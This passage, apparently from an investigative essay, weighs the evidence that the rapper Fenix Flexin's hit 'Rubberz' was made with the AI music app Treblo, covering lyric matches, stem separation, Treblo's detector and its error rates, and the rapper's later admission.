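Medasin told WIRED that there were "just way too many coincidences" and called it "a mathematical impossibility that he did not use Treblo", a remark The Daily Wire also quoted. Matching phrases can't prove a literal impossibility, because a person could have written every one of them. He presumably meant that so many matches were very unlikely to arise by chance, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

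Suppose one song has *m* lines and another has *n*, and let *r* be the chance that a line taken from each would strike a listener as a match. The expected number of matches is

*λ* = *m n r*

If matches arise independently, the chance of finding at least four is approximately

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*λ*) (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6)

Two songs of 40 lines each offer 1,600 pairs of lines to compare. If one pair in 500 would seem to match by chance, *λ* is 3.2, and the chance of four or more matches is about 40%. If the rate is one in 5,000, *λ* is 0.32 and the chance falls to about one in 3,000. Both rates are invented, but neither is absurd for human songs on the same theme. WIRED's results suggest that several matches are close to certain if Treblo wrote the words. The likelihood ratio in favor of Treblo would then be about 2.5 at the first rate and about 3,000 at the second. A control like the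 one above would show which rate is closer to the truth.

The simple formula probably understates how often matches occur by chance. Images of wealth tend to appear together, so a song that mentions a diamond chain is more likely than most to mention full pockets and champagne. Each additional song Medasin generated would also have given him another 1,600 pairs to search. WIRED's examples from his test appear to come from one song, but the magazine doesn't say how many he made before it.

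Even if the figure were one in 3,000, it would be the probability of finding such matches if Fenix Flexin had made the song without Treblo, not the probability that he made it without Treblo. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Among 3,000 human-written songs in the same vein, one on average would match this well by luck.

The calculation also compares Treblo only with human writers. If the rapper had taken his words from a chatbot that shares Treblo's habits, the matches would be about as likely and the ratio would be close to 1. The file name is useful because it points to one specific app. It is also largely independent of the lyrics, since a love of new wave could not put "Sonauto" in a file name, so multiplying the two ratios is more reasonable than it was for the clues that listeners collected in June. With the illustrative 100 for the file name and the weak 2.5 for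 the lyrics, the combined ratio is 250, which would turn odds of 1 to 10 into 25 to 1.

On those guesses, Medasin had a strong case that Treblo contributed to "Rubberz", but a weaker case that it generated the whole song. The matches are only in the lyrics, and a singer can take lyrics from a program and record them over a producer's beat. A song made that way would be AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, though it would still be hard to reconcile with the rapper's statement that he freestyled it. Determining whether Treblo also generated the vocals or the beat would require evidence from the recording, such as the stems the rapper posted in reply or a detector trained on Treblo's audio.

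### Who made the connection first

Medasin told WIRED that he had found the link to Treblo a month earlier, which would be around the end of June. He kept quiet because he assumed a journalist would investigate it and explain it to the public. According to WIRED, this did happen on a smaller scale, "perhaps most thoroughly" in Zinstrel, a newsletter about AI music, but the story did not attract wide attention until Medasin's video.

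Zinstrel's writer, Marcus Lawrence, is friendly to AI music. *Five Platforms Charting the Future of AI Music*, a Zinstrel issue from about the end of May, recommended several tools for making songs, listed new AI releases and promoted the newsletter's own streaming hub. It did not recommend Sonauto. Lawrence therefore has little reason to discredit a hit by linking it to AI, though he may like the idea that an AI song could become a hit.

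WIRED does not say which clues Zinstrel had published, or when. The Zinstrel article that Stereogum cited on 4 August, with a comment from Treblo's co-founder, appeared on 3 August, so it was not the earlier reporting. If Lawrence had found Treblo on his own, two people would have identified the same app independently, which would add some weight to the case. The second report would add very little if either had learned of the app from the other, or both from the same social media post.

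WIRED also doesn't make clear how Medasin found the app. If he read the file name first, he had only one app to test, and its lyrics could easily have been nothing like those of "Rubberz". If he came across the app some other way and noticed the resemblance, the file name was a separate check on his guess. Either would be stronger evidence than if he had tried dozens of generators until one sounded right, because that would have given him many more chances of a coincidental match.

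## 30 and 31 July: the stems posted in reply

Fenix Flexin replied to Medasin's video by posting what he said was the original project file for "Rubberz", along with its stems. A project file is a session in music software that shows a song's separate tracks, edits and effects. A stem is one layer of the recording, saved as its own audio file. The material mattered because a text-to-music generator normally produces a finished mix without a project file. Fenix Flexin also sent Medasin private messages, and he deleted the post within hours.

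### When he posted

WIRED dates the post to the afternoon of Thursday 30 July and describes a video of the project file. Stereogum wrote at 10:29 a.m. Eastern time on Friday that he had responded with stems "a few hours ago" and that the post was already gone. The two times don't quite agree, since even 6 p.m. on Thursday in Los Angeles was more than 13 hours before Stereogum published.

Instagram builds each post's address from a number that includes the time the post was created. The address in Stereogum's article puts the post at about 8:15 p.m. Los Angeles time on Thursday, roughly seven hours after Medasin's video. That is later than the afternoon time WIRED gave and earlier than Stereogum's "few hours" suggests.

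*Rapper Denies That His Billboard-Charting Song Is AI-Generated* (Landymore, 2026) links to a different post, a video of the rapper going through a session in Pro Tools, a standard studio recording program. The time encoded in the post's address is about 8:45 a.m. on Friday in Los Angeles, more than an hour after Stereogum had reported the deletion. So he probably posted twice, the stems on Thursday night and the Pro Tools video the next morning, and WIRED's account may merge the two. The times are approximate because a post can go live somewhat later than Instagram creates its address.

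The deletion is weak evidence. Someone caught with a fake would take it down, but so might an artist who was being mocked in the comments or whose label did not want his stems in circulation.

### Medasin's reading

Medasin replied in a series of Instagram Stories. He wrote that Fenix Flexin was "desperately DMing me" and sharing what the rapper thought was evidence of project files, so Medasin may have seen more than the public did.

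Medasin believed that the rapper had taken a song generated by Treblo and run it through a stem separator, which split it into vocals, instruments, bass and drums. He thought the rapper had then recorded layers of his own voice over the song and put them underneath the four stems in the session to make it look legitimate. "I am 100% certain that that's what he's doing," Medasin wrote. WIRED reported that many producers commenting on the post also suspected a separator, though some had presumably seen Medasin's posts first.

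On this reading, the rapper's real voice was somewhere in the session, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the song was "fully" AI-generated. The layers may be audible on the released single, in which case a person sang at least part of it, or he may have recorded them after 30 July to fill out a session, in which case they aren't evidence of how the record was made. The Stories, as Stereogum quoted them, don't make clear which Medasin meant. The recording dates of the vocal files would settle the question and help test the rapper's later statement, quoted by The Verge, that he didn't know what the app was "till we mixed".

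### How a stem separator works

A finished song is roughly the sum of its parts:

*x* = *s*_vocals + *s*_bass + *s*_drums + *s*_other

Only the mix *x* is known, and infinitely many combinations of four signals add up to it, so the separator needs to have learned what voices, basses and drums usually sound like.

Many separators, like most AI-music detectors, first turn the mix into a spectrogram, here a grid *X*(*f*, *t*) of frequency against time. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026), a replication of one well-known model, computes it from overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (about 46 milliseconds), with a new one every 12 milliseconds. In a common design, a neural network then estimates a mask *M_j* for each source *j*, which gives that source's share of every cell:

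*Ŝ_j*(*f*, *t*) = *M_j*(*f*, *t*) × *X*(*f*, *t*)

The program converts each masked grid back into sound, and four stems come out.

Training requires songs whose true stems are available, and these are scarce. The replication used a public collection of 150, with 86 for training. To create more training examples, the researchers took vocals, bass, drums and other instruments from different songs, cut three-second pieces, changed their loudness at random and added them together. They also left out each piece one time in ten, so that the network would learn to leave a stem silent. The mixtures make no musical sense, but their true stems are known, and earlier work had found that such training improves separation.

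The network processes a Treblo song the same way as one made by a person. It returns a drum stem even if no separate drum track ever existed.

Stem-separation software was easy to get by July 2026. Sound On Sound's *n-Track Studio gains stem separation* describes a music program that splits a mix into bass, drums, vocals and everything else, on separate tracks. Mix's *desktop based stem splitter app debuts* describes a free program that produces the same four stems on the user's computer. Pro Tools did not get a built-in separator until 5 November, according to the press release *Avid accelerates music creation and audio post production* (2026). In July, a Pro Tools user would have had to separate the song with other software and import the files, which takes a few minutes.

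### What separation does to the sound

Researchers usually grade a separated stem by its signal-to-distortion ratio, or SDR. In simplified form, with *s* the true stem and *ŝ* the estimate,

SDR = 10 log₁₀ ( ‖*s*‖² / ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖² )

in decibels. At 10 dB the error has a tenth of the energy of the true stem. Ding (2026), in *Beyond SDR*, ran four freely available separators on 50 songs with known stems and got these median scores:

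| Stem | Spleeter (2019) | HT-Demucs (2022) | BS-Roformer (2023) | SCNet-XL (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 6.35 | 8.63 | 10.78 | 10.87 |
| Drums | 5.69 | 10.06 | 11.68 | 11.63 |
| Bass | 4.96 | 9.78 | 9.68 | 10.87 |
| Other | 4.22 | 6.51 | 8.12 | 8.00 |

Even with the best models, the error is about 8% of the signal's energy for the vocal stem and about 15% for the "other" stem. On a synth-pop song, most of the arrangement apart from the drums and bass would be in the "other" stem, so it would be the first one to examine.

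Some of the error is leakage, such as a trace of the singer in the drums. The rest is artifacts, meaning damage added by the processing itself. In BS-Roformer's drum stems, Ding measured leakage at about 1/78 of the wanted sound and artifacts at about a tenth. With a recent separator, then, a listener should expect damaged drum hits more than traces of the singer. All three newer models kept the hits at nearly the right times but changed how sharply they began. BS-Roformer distorted the starts of the hits about twice as much as SCNet-XL did, though the two had almost the same SDR.

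*Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (2026) reports that scores of this kind correlate poorly with listeners' ratings. Ding's test songs also had true stems for comparison, but a song that a generator produced as a single mix has none.

Leakage can also have an ordinary cause. *The Spheres Dataset* (2025) measured how much sound from the rest of an orchestra reaches the microphones meant for one section. A singer's microphone can likewise pick up the beat from headphones. But the sound of a software synthesizer or drum machine never passes through a microphone, so a trace of singing in one of those tracks would be hard to explain without a separator.

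### What a session built from scratch contains

A producer making a song like "Rubberz" from scratch would typically have separate tracks for the kick drum, snare, hi-hats, bass and each synthesizer part. Many of these tracks would hold note data (MIDI), a list of pitches, timings and strengths that a software instrument turns into sound. Anyone with the project file could change a chord or swap the synthesizer. The vocal tracks would include abandoned takes, edits where the engineer joined two takes, and the voice before Auto-Tune and reverb. The project folder would usually also contain earlier saves of the unfinished song.

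A forger could supply some of this. Suno's 11 June product note, *Stem Separation improvements* (2026), describes automatic splitting into 12 categories or extraction from a list of nearly 100 instruments, so a session with a dozen tracks is weak evidence against the allegation. Note data can also come from a finished recording, and Bedroom Producers Blog (2025) called one program for converting piano audio to MIDI "surprisingly good". False starts and half-finished versions are harder to fake, because a separator can't recover a take that was never in the mix.

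### The innocent explanation

Human-made sessions often look sparse too. A rap producer often sends out the beat as a single stereo file or a few stems, and an engineer adds the vocals in a different program, such as Pro Tools. So even if people made all of "Rubberz", its session could have very few instrumental tracks, with the synthesizers and note data still on Purps on the Beat's computer. Teams also export songs as separate files for vocals, bass, drums and everything else, for use by remixers and in live shows.

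A producer who has lost a project file might run a separator on his own old beat to turn down the drums. Clear signs of separation in the posted stems would therefore show that someone had used a separator, but not that Treblo had made the music.

The vocal stem is harder to explain. A beat usually comes without a lead vocal, and a singer who has his own takes doesn't need to extract his voice from a mix. If the lead in the session was a separated file, a finished song with singing on it must have existed first. That song might have been an earlier demo of his own, but he would then have had to show the demo to support that explanation.

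With the audio files and the session folder, an engineer could check several things:

| What to check | Stems separated from a finished song | Stems exported from a human-made session |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the stems | Often rebuilds the source mix almost exactly | Often differs from the released song, because mastering came afterwards |
| Leakage | Sound that leaks into one stem is missing from another | Leakage leaves no matching gap |
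| Pauses in a part | Faint remains of other parts | Silence in software-instrument tracks, once any effects die away |
| Lead vocal | One continuous file with effects already on it | Dry takes, mistakes and joins available in the session |
| File dates | All four stems created together | Takes and saves spread over days or weeks before 5 June |

The leakage check follows from the masks. In many separators the four masks add up to 1 in every cell, so the estimated stems add up to the mix and their errors cancel:

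Σ_*j* (*ŝ_j* − *s_j*) = 0

A syllable that has leaked into the drums should be weaker in the vocals or another stem. Not every separator ensures this, so finding no weaker syllable would not clear the rapper.

Landymore reports that the songwriter and podcaster Charlie Harding told The Verge that backing vocals on the released version of "Rubberz" "duck in and out unexpectedly". A separator can cause this by putting a quiet voice in the wrong stem, and a generator might also produce it. If a separator was responsible, someone used it while making the record, before the song came out in June, because a separation done in late July for Instagram could not have affected a recording already on sale.

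### What a project file can prove

Viewers can make almost none of these checks from a video of a screen. They can see track names and waveforms and hear whatever the person plays, but they can't subtract one file from another or open the folder of old saves. Producers who thought the session looked separated were judging by its appearance. Their experience gives that judgment some weight, but a human-made session reduced to four stems could look much the same.

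A complete project would have been far more persuasive. Purps on the Beat could have opened the original beat, with its notes and synthesizer settings, and exported it again in front of an independent engineer. To fake a close match with the instrumental on the record, a forger would have had to rebuild every sound, which is possible in principle but very laborious. File dates are easier to fake, so copies that the label or a cloud storage service had kept since the spring would be better evidence than dates on the rapper's own computer.

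A complete session is good evidence of how people made a recording but much weaker evidence of who composed the song. A musician can generate a song with an app, learn it, replay every part and sing it himself. The takes and note data would be real, but the tune and words would have come from the app. A missing session doesn't prove that a generator made the song either, since musicians do lose files.

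### The follow-up video and the promise

Medasin had said in his Stories that he would have to make another video, which would be more embarrassing for the rapper. He had made it by 4 August, and Stereogum described it as a demonstration of how easily a producer can break down an existing track with a separator. Anyone with a copy of "Rubberz" could therefore have produced a similar set of four stems, so they lose most of their value as a defence. The video doesn't show that Fenix Flexin made his stems that way. Medasin would have needed to test the posted audio to show that, and Stereogum mentions no such test.

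He also wrote that he would "publicly apologize and let that be known" if he found any truth in the rapper's replies. He had already declared himself certain, so he was not a neutral judge, but he would have had difficulty dismissing dated takes or the original beat in public. WIRED reported a few days later that neither Fenix Flexin nor Purps on the Beat had said anything more about the project-file video or why it had come down, and that neither had answered its requests for comment.

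## 2 to 5 August: Treblo's own detector flags the song

Treblo put up a web page titled "Was This Made With Treblo?" late on Sunday 2 August, three days after Medasin's first video. Stereogum dates the page to Monday. Visitors could submit a recording and get an estimate of whether it came from the app. WIRED submitted "Rubberz" and got the answer "Very likely Treblo". Stereogum uploaded the MP3 from the song's SoundCloud page and got the same answer.

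The second result adds almost nothing to the first, because the same program should give the same answer for the same song. It does confirm that the page worked as WIRED described and that the result held for a compressed copy.

### What the company released

The page runs the Treblo AI Music Classifier. Treblo published its code under an open-source license, so anyone can inspect and run it. According to The Verge's *Sure seems like Fenix Flexin used AI music generator Treblo*, the classifier detects songs generated with Treblo but not those from other AI tools. A negative result is therefore not evidence that people made a song, since a song generated with Suno should get one too.

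Reporters saw the detector give the grades "Very likely Treblo" and "Likely Treblo", and The Verge adds that the verdict on "Rubberz" came with "high confidence". None of these reports explains what score a song needs for each grade.

In its blog post, quoted by WIRED, the company described the classifier as "tuned to detect songs made with Treblo with little to no modification". It also said the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs not made with Treblo. WIRED and Stereogum give no figure for the share of Treblo songs it misses.

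The classifier also had to recognise the right version of the model. According to 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the second version gave way to "v3 Preview" at the renaming on 3 June. Snippets of "Rubberz" were already online by then, so if Treblo made the song, it probably used the older model. Outside detectors can fail on a version they were not trained on, as Bordovský found with Suno. Treblo's makers could avoid this if they had kept the older model, and according to 凤凰网, paying users can switch back to older versions.

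### How the maker of a generator can detect its songs

The reports on the classifier don't explain which features of a recording it uses. One method that would suit a company in Treblo's position appears in Deezer's *deepfake-detector*, the research code behind a different detector. It relies on the autoencoder, which compresses music and rebuilds it. The developer takes a human recording *x* and passes it through the encoder *E* and the decoder *D*:

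*x̂* = *D*(*E*(*x*))

The copy *x̂* has the same tune, singer and arrangement as *x*. If the developer also compresses both files the same way, the only difference is the damage the autoencoder did. A network trained to tell the originals from the copies has to learn to recognise that damage, because genre and style are the same in both. Deezer found that a detector trained only on such pairs could also recognise music generated entirely from prompts.

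Treblo has its own decoder and could make millions of these pairs. A detector built this way should be good at ignoring a song's style, which would answer the worry that it was only reacting to 1980s synthesizers. But it could also flag human music that had passed through the decoder, as in Bordovský's Encodec test, and Treblo's inpainting feature might cause this.

凤凰网 describes the feature as the app's main early selling point. The program turns a whole song into one stretch of latents. The user selects a passage to change, and the program locks everything else, replaces the passage with noise and refines that noise until it fits the music on either side. It then decodes the entire stretch back into sound. If a musician could load his own recording and rewrite only the chorus, the verses he had sung himself would also pass through the decoder and might carry its marks. The article doesn't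 specify whether the app accepted outside recordings for editing in the spring of 2026.

A positive result is also no guide to who wrote the words, because users can supply their own lyrics.

### What "little to no modification" implies

The detector result can still help show whether the released record contains audio from Treblo, which Medasin's lyric comparison could not. If people had taken only the words or a rough demo from the app and recorded the song afresh, the new recording would not have passed through Treblo's decoder, so a detector that looks for the decoder's marks should not flag it. If the detector works as the company says, "Very likely Treblo" means that the record probably contains audio from the app.

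Treblo's detector gives one verdict for the whole file, so it does not show how much of the record was generated. The rapper could have sung over a Treblo instrumental or, as Medasin suspected, added layers of his own voice to a finished Treblo song. A detector tuned to lightly modified songs would presumably give a weaker result as people replaced more of the original. The top grade therefore suggests that a large share of the sound was generated, but nobody has published the measurements needed to convert the grade into a percentage.

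The standard way to get such measurements is to alter a large set of tracks and run detectors on them. *The AI music arms race* did this with several detectors and 30,000 full tracks, 20,000 of which came from users of Suno and Udio. The equivalent for Treblo would be to generate a few thousand songs, then master some, change the pitch of others, replace the drums in others, and put new vocals over the rest. If songs with a human lead vocal rarely reached "Very likely Treblo", the result for "Rubberz" would count against the rapper's account of how he recorded it, but if they usually did, the result would reveal little about the voice.

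### What an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means

Sources disagree on the rate. A repost of the opening of The Verge's article puts it at less than 1 in 1,000. A summary of the same article on the AI news site AInauten gives 1 in 10,000, as do WIRED and Stereogum, and Stereogum quotes the company directly. Treblo almost certainly published the 1 in 10,000 figure.

Even so small a rate produces many mistakes in a large catalogue. Suppose a streaming service scans 100 million songs that were not made with Treblo, and the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000:

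100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000

The service would wrongly flag about 10,000 songs. If the catalogue also held 10,000 songs made with Treblo and the detector caught 90% of them, it would flag 9,000 songs correctly, so slightly less than half of all flagged songs would have been made with Treblo. Removing every flagged song would be unfair to thousands of musicians.

Reporters tested "Rubberz" because there were already reasons to suspect it, so the odds before the test were higher than for a song found in a scan of that kind. With the same 90% detection rate, a flag multiplies the odds that the song was made with Treblo by 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000. Odds of only 1 to 10 before the test would become 900 to 1 after it.

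Both the 90% and the starting odds are illustrations. The conclusion is not very sensitive to either, but it does depend on the error rate:

| False positive rate for songs like "Rubberz" | A flag multiplies the odds by | Odds after a flag, starting from 1 to 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

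The detector's false-positive rate could be higher for songs like "Rubberz" than its average. It might wrongly flag hardly any folk, jazz and old rock records, but more songs with heavily tuned vocals over synthesizers. It could also mistake another generator's songs for Treblo's, since a rival's decoder could leave similar marks. The published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which songs the company tested.

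A rate this low also takes a large test to establish. If a detector's true rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* songs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.0001, that chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. To support its claim at the usual 95% confidence, the company would therefore have needed to test roughly 30,000 songs with no false flags, or a larger number with a few false flags.

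The test of this particular song could also have been flawed. Treblo's makers knew about "Rubberz" before they released the classifier. If they had included it among their training examples of Treblo songs, the detector would have flagged it however it was made. The reports contain no evidence that they did. But even a 1% chance of such a flaw raises the effective false positive rate to about 1 in 100 and puts "Rubberz" in the bottom row of the table. That matters far more than whether the company's figure should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

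Since the classifier's code became public on 3 August, a musician can alter a generated song until the classifier stops flagging it. This makes negative results weaker evidence for songs released after that date. "Rubberz" could not have been altered this way before its release, because it had already been on sale for two months.

### The accusation against Tyga

On Saturday 1 August, the day before Treblo put up its page, Medasin posted a video about another rapper, Tyga. According to WIRED, he alleged that Tyga had used Treblo for at least part of his new album. He pointed out that Tyga and Fenix Flexin had appeared together in videos, were on the same label and had both gone from rapping to 1980s-style crooning. He also said that an AI-music detector a friend was developing had flagged one of Tyga's songs.

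This was a much weaker case than the one against "Rubberz". Artists on the same label often copy a sound that is selling, and they can do so without sharing software. It is hard to give any weight to a friend's unfinished detector with no published error rate. WIRED's account of the video mentions no file name or matching lyrics.

The stronger evidence came from Treblo's classifier. When WIRED submitted a track that Tyga had released in early July, the classifier rated it "Likely Treblo", a grade below its result for "Rubberz". It is unclear whether the company's error rate of 1 in 10,000 covers that grade. A detector's false positive rate depends on the cut-off, so if the figure applies only to "Very likely", songs not made with Treblo must be rated "Likely" or higher at least that often, and perhaps much more often.

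The lower grade could mean that people had changed the generated audio more, that only some parts came from the app, or that the detector was wrong. Tyga later said he had used AI only for some synthesizers and guitar solos, according to TMZ's *Tyga Defends ‘$TARFACE’ After Pitchfork’s 0/10 Rating, Responds to Doja Cat Diss* (2026). The result for one track can't confirm or refute that, and it isn't evidence about the rest of his album.

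### What Tremblay said

In the same few days, Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay said that "someone appears to have used our model" and had arrived at music that appealed to millions of listeners, which he called exciting. WIRED carried the remark, the newsletter Zinstrel published it on Monday 3 August, and Gazetteer SF received it by email on Wednesday 5 August. The wording is the same each time, so this was one prepared statement rather than three separate confirmations.

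The statement is also carefully worded. "Someone" does not identify the user, "appears" suggests an inference, and "used our model" does not specify how much of the recording came from it. The description would fit a musician who generated an instrumental and sang over it as well as one who released the app's output untouched.

Press accounts went further. Stereogum wrote that Tremblay had "seemingly confirmed" that the song was created with the software, which is fair only with the word "seemingly". Gazetteer SF introduced the same quotation by reporting that he called the track "likely entirely generated" with the service. He may have told the reporter more than the article quotes, but the quoted sentence doesn't support "entirely". By the end of November, 凤凰网 was describing "Rubberz" without hedging as the first charting song confirmed to be AI-generated, and said Tremblay had confirmed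 that Treblo was used.

### What the company could have known

Treblo may have had better evidence than its classifier. 凤凰网 lists priority computing and no queues among the benefits of a paid subscription, which implies that the model runs on the company's machines rather than users' phones. If so, every Treblo song exists there at least briefly, along with the request that produced it. It is less certain that the company keeps the songs, but the app apparently stores them for some time, since a YouTube commenter quoted in the article advised users to download all their creations in case they disappeared one day.

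The company could have searched stored songs for "Rubberz" by audio fingerprint, the method that apps such as Shazam use to identify songs. The program finds the strongest points in a recording's spectrogram and records pairs of them by their two frequencies and the time between them. Copies of the same recording share many pairs, all shifted by the same amount of time, while songs that only sound alike share few. Because a generator starts each song from new random noise, a match would be close to conclusive. The stored entry might also show the date, the style tags and whether the user had typed in the lyrics, which would help considerably in establishing who wrote what.

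"Appears" would be an odd word for Tremblay to use after finding such a match. It would be natural if Tremblay had only run the classifier, or had found the file but did not want to disclose a customer's activity. A failed search would not prove much either, since the user could have deleted the song or an engineer could have altered it too heavily for the fingerprint to match. WIRED, Stereogum and Gazetteer SF don't report that the company searched its records or that anyone asked it to.

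### The company's interest

Treblo stood to gain from a positive result, which could link the four-person company and its little-known app to a hit. 凤凰网 called the song an unexpectedly effective advertisement. But the roughly 180,000 downloads Treblo reports don't show such a benefit, because they came in the two weeks after the renaming, in the first half of June, well before Medasin's video made the connection widely known.

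*Treblo kan Taylor Swift nadoen* (Hans, 2026), an article on a Dutch site about music streaming, cites estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb of 1.6 million visits to Treblo in September, compared with 1.1 million to Udio and 75.5 million to Suno. There is no comparable figure for the months before August, so it isn't possible to tell how much of Treblo's traffic came from the dispute. Treblo introduced a paid version at $9.99 a month on 4 November.

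Treblo had no obvious grievance against the rapper. 凤凰网 reports that songs from the app's free tier come with a license for commercial use, so releasing one on a record label would not in itself break the app's rules. Flagging the song also carried risks for the company, because a public detector is unwelcome to customers who want to pass off generated songs as their own, and attention is awkward for a business that won't disclose its training data. Hans reports that Tremblay said in January only that the training songs were probably the same ones competitors used, and that the music lawyer John Strohm expects lawsuits, possibly once Treblo earns enough to be worth suing.

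On balance, the company's interest is a reason to check its claim rather than dismiss it. Publishing the code would have been a strange choice if the company had planned to fake a result, because any programmer could test the classifier on thousands of songs and embarrass the company within a day.

### Whether anyone has checked

WIRED noted in early August that nobody had independently reviewed how well the detector worked. On 30 November, 凤凰网 praised Treblo for opening its model to public audit and repeated the company's error rate, but cited no audit. Coverage of the case through November doesn't mention one either, though an audit may have gone unnoticed.

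An outsider could do most of this testing without Treblo's help. Songs released before the company was founded in 2023 can't have come from its app, so 30,000 of them would provide a clean first test for false positives. The tester would also need recent songs with well-documented sessions, because older music lacks some of the neural effects that studios use now, and a few thousand songs from Suno and Udio. To measure how many Treblo songs the detector misses, the tester could generate them with the app, which is free and unlimited. The most useful set for this dispute would be human-made synth-pop with heavy pitch correction and reverb, because that is how Fenix Flexin described "Rubberz".

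## 7 August: the admission and the argument over disclosure

By the morning of Friday 7 August, Fenix Flexin had stopped denying that AI played a part in "Rubberz" and had conceded it in a reply under one of his own Instagram posts. According to The Verge, a commenter there had brought up Tyga's admission that he relied on AI for his album. In the reply, which Catlin quotes in full, Fenix Flexin wrote that he had never said he didn't use AI, only that it "had nun to do with the recording process". He added that he hadn't known what the app was "till we mixed it and erybody started commenting", and advised people to "keep up with the times or get left behind".

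Tyga changed his position quickly. Landymore reported him as denying AI use on 4 August, and Gazetteer SF still had him denying it "vehemently" in an article that quotes an email of 5 August. AfroTech dates his admission, in an interview with the magazine Vibe, to 6 August. Catlin links to a copy of the reply on X. The time encoded in that post's address is about 8:50 a.m. in Los Angeles on 7 August, so the rapper probably answered within a day or so of Tyga's interview.

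Fenix Flexin also seems to have borrowed Tyga's wording. Tyga had said there was "nothing wrong with using technology as a tool", and Fenix Flexin wrote the same sentence with "ain't" and "new" added. Treblo's detector had made Fenix Flexin's earlier position hard to defend, and Tyga had just shown him a way to give it up without apologizing.

### The reply and the earlier denials

His claim that he "never said" he didn't use AI is the hardest to accept. On 9 June he had answered "No sirrrrrrr" under his On The Radar video, where, as Complex reported, commenters were saying that he had used AI or that the voice wasn't his. He can defend the claim only by arguing that he was talking about how he recorded the song. His 2 June interview supports him a little, because Stereogum noticed at the time that he didn't deny using AI. The host Bootleg Kev's report that he had called the song "not AI"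 is secondhand, and the artist could have meant only that a program hadn't generated the whole song.

His statement about the recording process is closer to what he said in June, when he insisted that he had recorded the song like all his music. But he had also said, as quoted by XXL, that the "only difference" was Auto-Tune, reverb and a fake accent. If an AI app supplied any of the words or music, that list was incomplete, unless he used such apps on his other records too.

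"Recording process" is also vague, since it could mean the time he spent at the microphone or the whole job of making the record. In the first sense, his statement could still be true even if AI wrote the words, composed the tune or produced the entire instrumental.

The dates of the mixing session and of an old Instagram Story would help to test the rapper's remark about the app. The mix must have been finished before Empire released the song on 5 June, and people were already commenting on the snippets by then, so the two events he mentions could have happened in the same few weeks. But Medasin found a file name ending in "Sonauto.mp3" in the Story. If the rapper posted it before the mix, he had a file with the app's name on his screen before he says he knew what the app was. Someone could have sent him the file, and he might not have noticed the name or cared about it.

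If he is telling the truth, someone else presumably brought in the app. He didn't say who, and his remark isn't evidence against Purps on the Beat or any other collaborator.

Several publications reported a larger admission than he made. The Fader wrote that he had admitted making the song with Treblo, but he didn't name the app, though given the timing he almost certainly meant Treblo. Catlin wrote that he had been using AI "all along", which is nearly the opposite of his claim that he learned about the app during mixing. The Verge was the most careful, writing that he "appears to have admitted" using AI. He didn't say how much of the song came from a model, and neither The Fader, three days later, nor Defector's column quotes a fuller explanation.

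### How people and the app may have divided the work

After the reply there is little reason to defend the idea that people made "Rubberz" without any AI. Four other accounts remain:

| Account | What fits | What is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The app generated the whole recording, and people only mixed it | The classifier's top grade, the unfamiliar voice, the similar lyrics | His insistence that he recorded it |
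| The app generated the recording, and he layered his voice into it | The same evidence, and Medasin's description of the session | His claim that AI had no part in the recording |
| The app generated the instrumental, and he sang the lead | His August reply | The unfamiliar voice and the similar lyrics |
| The app generated a draft, and people recorded it all again | The file name, the similar lyrics, part of his reply | The classifier's top grade |

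The simplest explanation of the sound is that the whole recording was generated. That would account for both the classifier's top grade and the unfamiliar voice, but a single result for the whole file can't rule out a human vocal over the generated music.

The layered version explains the same evidence about as well. It would also give the rapper some basis for saying he had recorded the song, because he would have sung on it, but AI would still have had a great deal to do with the recording.

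His August statement best fits a human vocal over a generated instrumental. Singers often receive a finished beat without knowing what software produced it, so he could have recorded his part in the usual way and heard about the app later. The words would then be his own, consistent with his claim that he freestyled them, and their resemblance to Treblo's lyrics would be a coincidence. That is possible, since nobody has measured how often human writers produce the same images.

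The last account is the weakest. If musicians had replaced all the generated audio, a classifier that tests for traces of Treblo's decoder should not have flagged the record. He would also have needed to sing from the draft, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he had no idea what the app was until the mix, though he could have worked from a demo that someone else had generated.

Comparing voices could distinguish between some of these accounts. On 24 June, andrejgee wrote that the rapper planned an album of similar songs, and that a snippet he played on Channel 5 sounded "much more like his regular voice". This could mean that he sings this kind of music himself, or that his own singing doesn't sound like "Rubberz". The snippet would be a fairer reference for a voice comparison than his rap records because it is in the same style as "Rubberz", but an investigator would first need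 to establish that it wasn't AI-generated.

The footage of him performing the song is less useful as evidence. XXL described him singing along with it in clubs and interviews, which anyone could do without having made the record.

There is therefore good evidence that the released recording contains sound from Treblo. The evidence about whether he sings the lead is much weaker, so it is less clear whether the record was AI-generated or AI-assisted.

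### The first AI hit on the Hot 100?

The Fader called "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated song to reach the Hot 100. Defector called it the first AI record to do so, which is a broader claim and easier to disprove.

If "AI record" means any record made with the help of machine learning, the term includes the Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023), which reached the Hot 100's top ten. Engineers used a machine-learning model to separate John Lennon's voice from an old home demo. Few people would call the result an AI song, because the model cleaned up a human performance rather than inventing one, so the definition has to exclude it.

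A narrower definition would require some generated sound, but it could still cover a record in which the generated part is small. In 2024 the comedian Willonius Hatcher released "BBL Drizzy", a joke about the rapper Drake. *AI-generated ‘BBL Drizzy’ started as a Drake joke* (Roytburg, 2024) describes the track as AI-generated. Any hit that sampled it would contain AI-generated audio, even if people had written and performed everything else.

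*The music industry is getting used to AI* (Beck, 2025) traces the rise of "I Run", by the British dance act Haven, to teasers that the act shared in October 2025. An act that has used AI for a vocal can hire a singer and re-record the part once a song takes off, so anyone who wants to count such a song as an earlier AI hit needs to know which version people were streaming in the week it charted.

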